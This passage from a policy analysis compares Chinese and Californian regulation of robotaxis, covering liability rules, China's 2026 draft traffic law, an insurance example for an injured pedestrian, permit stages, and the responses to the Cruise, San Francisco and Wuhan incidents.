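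The maker's liability does not depend on fault. Under article 1202 of the Civil Code, the victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, and article 1203 allows a claim against either the maker or the seller. A product is defective if it is unreasonably dangerous, and failing a national safety standard is enough to show a defect. Passing the standard is not a complete defence. 沈 describes two cases in which a firework flew sideways and destroyed someone's eye, and the courts found a defect even though the makers had passed official inspections. Once the mandatory standard GB 44721-2026 applies, a robotaxi that fails it would therefore be defective, and a court could still find a defect in one that passes.

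A maker is also not liable if the defect did not exist when the product entered circulation, or if scientific knowledge at that time was not enough to detect it. Both defences could matter for automated cars. For example, a company can send a faulty update to a car years after selling it, then argue that the car had no defect when it left the factory. Courts should be slow to accept that argument if the company wrote the update.

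Criminal liability is the least developed part of the liability rules. Traffic law calls for prosecution when someone breaks its rules and causes death, serious injury or major loss in circumstances that amount to a crime. When the driver's seat is empty, a prosecutor would have to find a person responsible for the failure, perhaps an engineer who ignored a known fault or a remote operator who gave a reckless command. No special rule for automated driving makes that easier.

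### The August 2026 draft law

The State Council submitted a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law to the national legislature on 25 August 2026. The draft, *中华人民共和国道路交通安全法（修订草案）* (2026), has a nine-article chapter on automated cars. The legislature published it on 28 August for 30 days of comment. It needs further readings and the votes of more than half of the Standing Committee's members (安, 2026, *道交法修订草案新增专章规定 自动驾驶汽车正走进现实*). The latest confirmed step is the first reading, and the draft leaves the law's starting date blank.

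Under the draft, a maker or importer seeking approval for an automated car would first need a qualified laboratory to test whether the car complies with the traffic rules. The police would then register each car. A registered car could drive itself only within its design operating conditions, and the maker would have to ensure that the system could not switch on outside them.

If a car broke a traffic rule while the system was driving, the maker or importer would have to "accept handling" (接受处理) by the police. A maker that believed the offence was unrelated to automated driving would have to prove it. *为自动驾驶划定安全红线* (刘, 2026) quotes the law professor Zheng Zhifeng, who supports this change because it makes little sense to pursue the driver when the system is driving.

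The Chinese phrase in this provision refers to dealing with the police over an offence. Article 91 covers compensation separately and keeps the rules of article 76. Sixth Tone's *China Moves to Address Self-Driving Cars in National Law* describes the manufacturer as "legally responsible" for violations, which is fair, but readers could easily assume this includes accidents.

The fines are also small. A driver who stops in a traffic lane and causes an accident or another serious consequence would face a fine of 200 to 500 yuan. If the police imposed the maximum fine for each of a hundred stalled Apollo Go cars, the total would be 50,000 yuan, about a quarter of the price of one car. The police can also suspend a human driver's licence for three months, but they can't apply that penalty to a maker because it has no driving licence.

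Article 101 would be more useful in a fleet failure. It would have the police and other ministries assess the traffic risks of automated systems, and let the authorities order a maker to suspend or stop using a risky one. They could also require recalls and repairs. This would give the next halt a basis in national law, which the reported freeze of April 2026 apparently lacked, and it would apply to the system wherever it ran. The authorities would still have to decide whether the "automated-driving system" includes the cloud platform and the remote centre, as it should given what reportedly happened in Wuhan.

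Under the draft, the police could retrieve a car's data after an accident and would have to use a qualified body for any technical examination. The maker, or a firm acting for it, would have to cooperate. Automated cars would need compulsory insurance under rules that the State Council has yet to write, and the draft also encourages makers and owners to buy commercial insurance.

### What the draft leaves unsettled for Apollo Go

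The draft's chapter sets duties for makers, importers, owners and managers, but none specifically for the developer of the driving system or the operator of a fleet. That may not matter much for a private car, but with a robotaxi, one company can write the software, another can build the car and a third can run the service. The police would presumably refer the offence to the company that holds the production approval. If that were a carmaker using Baidu's software, it would be held responsible for driving decisions it neither designed nor supervised. The carmaker could recover the money from Baidu by contract, but only Baidu could correct the fault.

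A related problem arises when remote staff direct a car. If an operator in the control centre tells a stopped car to go round an obstacle and it crosses a solid line, the maker could argue that the instruction, not the automated function, caused the offence. The draft does not specify who would be responsible instead if that argument succeeded.

It is also unclear how much of the draft chapter would apply to cars running on city permits. Article 95 declares state support for tests and demonstrations, but the chapter contains no procedure for them. The compliance test applies only when a maker seeks production approval or an importer seeks an import permit, while the rule on offences has no such limit. Apollo Go's trial cars could therefore be subject to that rule without having passed the compliance test.

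For victims, the draft's most important omission concerns the burden of proof. The maker has to prove its case only when it disputes a traffic offence. A pedestrian who sues the maker for compensation must still prove that the car was defective, and the evidence is in company records that the draft opens to the police but not to the victim. Zheng Fei, who advised the government on the provisions, told Sixth Tone that they do not fully address civil compensation, product liability or criminal liability. He also warned that a maker could switch the system off or alter its records to avoid blame, and called for clearer rules on how long companies must keep data and how they must protect it from tampering.

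The simplest improvement would be to presume a defect whenever the automated system was driving and the maker failed to produce complete records. Makers control the records, so the rule would place little burden on an honest maker.

### A pedestrian's claim for 1.2 million yuan

Suppose an Apollo Go car with nobody on board hits a pedestrian, whose losses come to 1.2 million yuan. Most of that is compensation for disability and lost income, and the rest is medical costs well above the insurance limit. The car has compulsory insurance and the 5 million yuan of accident cover that the ministries' 2021 draft rules required for a road test.

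The compulsory insurance limits set in September 2020 are 180,000 yuan for death and disability and 18,000 yuan for medical costs. If the vehicle's side is not responsible, the limits fall to 18,000 and 1,800 yuan. The example assumes that these limits still apply and that the operator's policy covers its whole share.

| Finding | Compulsory insurer pays | Operator's further cover pays | Pedestrian bears |
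|---|---|---|---|
| Car fully responsible | 198,000 | 1,002,000 | 0 |
| Car mainly responsible (70%) | 198,000 | 701,400 | 300,600 |
| Car not at fault | 19,800 | Up to 118,020 | At least 1,062,180 |

In the first row, the compulsory insurer pays 198,000 yuan and the operator's policy pays the remaining 1,002,000. In the second row, the operator's side pays 70 per cent of that remainder. In the third row, the operator's side pays at most 10 per cent of the 1,180,200 yuan left after the lower compulsory limits.

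The operator's policy would cover the largest of these shares almost five times over. If the State Council set a higher compulsory limit for automated cars, the change would mainly move part of the bill in the first row from one insurer to another. The finding on fault matters far more to the pedestrian than the limit does, because the pedestrian could lose over a million yuan if the police found the car not at fault.

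Suppose the car was fully responsible and investigators trace the crash to a software defect. The pedestrian can still claim from the operator without proving the defect. The operator, or its insurer if the insurer paid, can then try to recover up to 1,002,000 yuan from the maker. A court might divide the loss, as one in Zhejiang did after an electric bicycle hit a pedestrian. The rider bore 80 per cent, and the maker bore 20 per cent because the bicycle was faster and heavier than its class allowed. At 20 per cent, the robotaxi's maker would owe 200,400 yuan. But that rider had also made mistakes, and an operator that maintained and supervised its cars properly would have a good argument for recovering the full amount.

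If Baidu both runs the service and supplies the software, recovery would mostly move money between parts of the same company, though an insurer that had paid the claim would still want its money back. The pedestrian could also sue the carmaker as the maker of the finished vehicle, and the carmaker would then have to recover its loss from Baidu.

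## How California handles the same steps

In California, the state licenses robotaxis through two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a driverless car may use public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates companies that carry passengers for hire, decides whether the car may take passengers and whether the company may charge them. A company needs the DMV's permit first, according to the CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposed ruling on robotaxi services.

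The California DMV proposed a rewrite of its rules in April 2025 and took three rounds of public comments, the last of which closed in February 2026, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. It adopted the final text on 28 April 2026. Some provisions applied at once, while new duties towards emergency services and a police notice for traffic offences began on 1 July. Monthly reports on stalled test cars became compulsory 120 days after the rules took effect.

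### From a test driver to paying passengers

| DMV permit | What the company must do first | Matching CPUC permit | Fares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | Test in controlled conditions | Drivered pilot | No |
| Driverless testing | Drive 50,000 miles with a test driver | Driverless pilot | No |
| Driverless deployment | Drive 50,000 miles on the driverless testing permit | Driverless deployment | Yes |

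At every stage the company has to describe its safety case, the same kind of structured argument that China's new mandatory standard requires. It covers hardware and software failures, risks specific to machine learning, cybersecurity and daily operations. The company describes its evidence but doesn't have to submit all of it. The DMV may consult outside experts, but unlike the Chinese trial rules, California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* does not require an independent laboratory to test the car before it goes on public roads.

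California also requires the company to show that it can pay $5 million in damages. Chinese rules require 5 million yuan, about $700,000, for each car. California's larger amount gives more protection after one severe crash, but it applies to the whole company, so it may give less if a large fleet causes many crashes.

The mileage requirements are also hard to rank. California's 50,000 miles (about 80,000 kilometres) is shared among all the company's test cars. Shenzhen requires 1,000 kilometres from each car, so a fleet of more than 80 would have to drive further there than in California. Beijing's 2019 rules required 100,000 kilometres before any passenger trial, even with a test driver at the wheel.

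For deployment, California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* also requires a year's record of crashes, hard braking and stalls. A permit has no expiry date, but the company must apply again before it adds an area, type of road or vehicle model, or raises the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. Such an application normally requires another 25,000 test miles. The company can add more cars of an approved model without applying again, whereas Beijing's departments set the total number of vehicles for each use.

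The CPUC's permits come after the DMV's. Its pilot permits allow only free rides, while its deployment permits let companies charge fares, according to the CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*. Applicants for either driverless programme must submit a passenger safety plan.

In June 2022 the CPUC gave Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, the first permit to charge fares for driverless rides. According to the CPUC's announcement, the permit covered 30 cars on selected San Francisco streets, at up to 30 miles per hour, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., but not in heavy rain or fog. Apollo Go began paid driverless rides in Wuhan two months later, with five cars operating only in the daytime.

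California now approves robotaxi service across much larger areas. In August 2026 the CPUC let Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, expand to the rest of the San Francisco Bay Area, to Sacramento, and to southern California from Los Angeles to the Mexican border (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*). In China, a company would need a permit from every city in such an area.

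### Remote staff and federal rules

California distinguishes between two kinds of remote worker. A remote driver steers or brakes the car from a distance, and needs a DMV permit and a clean driving record. A remote assistant only advises the car, for example by confirming that it may go round an obstacle, and needs a driving licence and training for that type of request. California sets no fixed ratio of staff to cars, while Shanghai starts from one remote operator per car. The company instead tells the DMV how it calculates the number of assistants it needs.

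The rules are more specific about emergencies. Since July 2026, remote staff have had to answer police and firefighters within 30 seconds and be able to stop or move the car as an officer directs. Local emergency officials can also declare an area off limits, and the company then has two minutes to instruct its fleet to leave. Passengers get a two-way link to remote staff, but the deployment rules set no deadline for answering them. Unless a police officer had called for them, the people stranded in Wuhan might have waited just as long under California's rules.

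The company must also monitor its cars over a redundant communications network and describe what they will do if the connection fails.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency, regulates the vehicle itself. American makers certify their own models as meeting federal safety standards, so the US has no equivalent of MIIT's approval of a model before sale. The DMV requires either that certification or a federal exemption for a car that does not meet the standards, as may be the case if it has no steering wheel. A maker that reports a safety defect to NHTSA must send the DMV a copy of the report the same day. If there is an open recall of the automated-driving system, the DMV can suspend the recalled cars immediately.

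### What cities and the public can do

California's cities have less power over robotaxis than Chinese cities do. The company must notify the local authorities in writing of the roads, dates and hours of operation, but it does not need their consent. San Francisco can argue its case at the CPUC like any other party, as its transport agency does, for example, in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

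The public can also formally take part in individual decisions. The DMV must give public notice of an application for driverless deployment and wait 30 days before approving it. A company seeking a driverless fare permit from the CPUC files a request, which others may protest. Staff then draft a resolution, and the commissioners vote on it. In August 2023, they approved expanded services for Cruise and Waymo through this process, over San Francisco's objections. According to the CPUC, the Waymo approval has since survived a legal challenge.

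| Step | China | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues the permit | City departments, under ministry rules | The DMV for road use, the CPUC for passengers |
| Role of cities | Choose roads, grant permits and may limit fleets | Receive notice, comment, and clear emergency areas |
| Published criteria | National minimum, with city rules that sometimes leave the figures to officials | Statewide mileage, insurance and safety-case requirements |
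| Public say on a permit | No public stage in Beijing's procedure | DMV notice, and CPUC protests and votes |
| Crash and performance data | Live data to officials, little of it published | Periodic reports to the agencies, many of them public |
| Suspension | Powers vary by city; ministries reportedly froze new permits in 2026 | DMV may restrict or suspend a company on listed grounds |
| Appeal | General administrative review and the courts | DMV hearing, then the courts |

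Chinese officials probably see more robotaxi data than California's do, though the Chinese public sees less than the public in California. Apollo Go's cars must send operating data to a city platform in Beijing, while California relies on company reports and answers to the DMV's questions. A company with a deployment permit reports mileage and stalled cars every quarter, and crashes on the federal timetable. The DMV has long posted crash reports on its website, and the CPUC posts quarterly data with some parts blacked out. The new deployment rules require companies to file reports but do not themselves require the reports to be published.

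California has also stopped requiring test companies to report every "disengagement", meaning each time the automated mode switched off. Newspapers used to rank companies by this figure. The DMV dropped the requirement because the reports included precautionary and routine interventions and gave it no "meaningful safety insights". Companies now report the cases in which a test driver took over because the system had failed. This is a better measure, though it depends more on the company's judgement of what counts as a failure.

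### Cruise in 2023 and the Chinese freeze in 2026

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Regulators usually want a car in trouble to pull over, and China's new standard favours this for Level 4, but here it made her injuries worse.

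On 24 October the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits. Its two main grounds were that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said Cruise had at first shown it video that ended before the dragging, but Cruise disputed this account. Cruise kept its permit to test with a driver, and Waymo carried on as before.

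China's reported freeze of April 2026 was almost the opposite of California's approach. It halted new permits for every company, including those whose cars had not failed, and nobody published the reasons. Pony.ai could keep running its cars, but Baidu's failure kept it from expanding.

A company whose permit is suspended immediately, as Cruise's was, now has five days to ask for a hearing, and the DMV must hold it within 21 days of the request. The suspension stays in force until then. The review is quick but not very independent, because the hearing officer comes from the DMV. For less urgent problems, the DMV normally gives 30 days' notice before suspending a deployment permit. It can also impose restrictions instead of a suspension, such as reducing the fleet, shortening operating hours or requiring a person in the car.

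California was still strict despite these protections. CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued* still listed all three of Cruise's permits as suspended in August 2026, and General Motors had stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024. Apollo Go, by contrast, was back to normal in four Chinese cities within three months of the Wuhan outage.

The Cruise case also exposes a weakness in California's method. The CPUC had approved Cruise's expansion after a long public process, only eleven weeks before the suspension. The DMV then depended on the company for the decisive video. In November 2024 the CPUC adopted broader reporting requirements covering collisions and other incidents that leave a vehicle stopped, according to Teslarati's *California regulators add new reporting requirements for self-driving cars*.

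### The San Francisco power cut and the Wuhan outage

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation blacked out much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions where the traffic lights had failed. Waymo explained within days that its cars treat a dead light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff. With so many lights out, the requests piled up and cars waited in the road for a response. The company paused its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

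As in the Wuhan outage, many cars in San Francisco needed something from one remote system at the same moment and did not get it. The trigger in San Francisco was outside the company, whereas in Wuhan it was probably Baidu's own cloud platform or the link to it.

China's regulators responded much more harshly than California's, although the police reported no injuries in Wuhan. California's agencies looked into the stalls but did not suspend Waymo, and eight months later the CPUC approved its large expansion. Waymo's quick public explanation may have helped it. In Wuhan, Apollo Go had still not fully restored its service by late November 2026, and the ministries reportedly had every city with robotaxis review its programme.

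The DMV's new rules on stalled cars build on its April 2025 proposal, which included a report on "vehicle immobilizations" months before the power cut. The final definition counts a driverless car stopped in a traffic lane only if someone has to retrieve it, or if a person at the scene or a remote driver has to drive it. It excludes a car that blocks a junction for ten minutes and then drives on with guidance from a remote assistant. Many of the San Francisco stalls were probably of this kind, so the CPUC's broader reports on stopped vehicles may be more useful for tracking them.

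California requires a company to describe how it tests its incident response plans, for example through simulations or dry runs. This is a weaker requirement than making the company cut the connection to a large part of its fleet and show what happens.

### Who answers for a traffic offence

California police had no practical way to ticket a car with nobody in it until 1 July 2026, when the DMV's rules put a 2024 state law, AB 1777, into effect. An officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks the driving as dangerous.

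The deployment rules attach no fine to the notice, although California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes it as letting police "cite" companies, and *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* uses the same word in its headline. The notice is a report to the licensing agency, which can demand video and sensor data and, if it finds an unreasonable risk, restrict the permit.

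Under China's draft traffic law, the maker could face a small fine. For a company the size of Baidu or Waymo, losing permission to operate matters far more than either procedure.

California has the better rule for deciding which company is responsible. Its definition of "manufacturer" includes anyone who modifies a vehicle by installing automated-driving technology, so Waymo is responsible for its system even when another company built the car. The Chinese draft could leave a carmaker responsible for Baidu's software. Neither the California notice nor the Chinese draft settles who compensates an injured person. Ordinary liability law still determines that.

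### Which system is stricter?

The Chinese system gives officials more discretion than the American one, and they can use it to restrict robotaxis or to permit them. At several steps, China's rules are at least as strict as America's. China requires laboratory tests before road tests, some of its cities fix the number of remote staff, and its officials can cap a fleet and watch its data live. People who describe China's rules as looser, as many do, usually have Wuhan's 3,000 square kilometres in mind. Others call China stricter because officials can halt anything, but a city can also approve a very large area without a public vote or a published explanation.

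The best argument for that discretion is speed. A Chinese city that trusts an operator can open whole districts to it, and the ministries can have every programme reviewed within weeks when a failure may reflect an industry-wide problem. California cannot order reviews outside the state. Its DMV took a year to turn its proposal into final rules, and Waymo waited until August 2026 for the CPUC to approve areas that the DMV had approved the year before.

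The speed of China's system comes with uncertainty for companies and the public. A company that has done nothing wrong can lose months of growth without learning what would end the halt, and people in Wuhan still do not know why the cars stopped.

California's advantage is that outsiders can check its decisions. Residents, competitors and researchers can read the criteria, the objections and many of the crash reports, and a suspended company knows what it has to fix. Besides the delay, the main drawback is for cities. San Francisco's police and firefighters have to deal with a stalled fleet, but the city, unlike Wuhan, cannot refuse to let a company add more cars.
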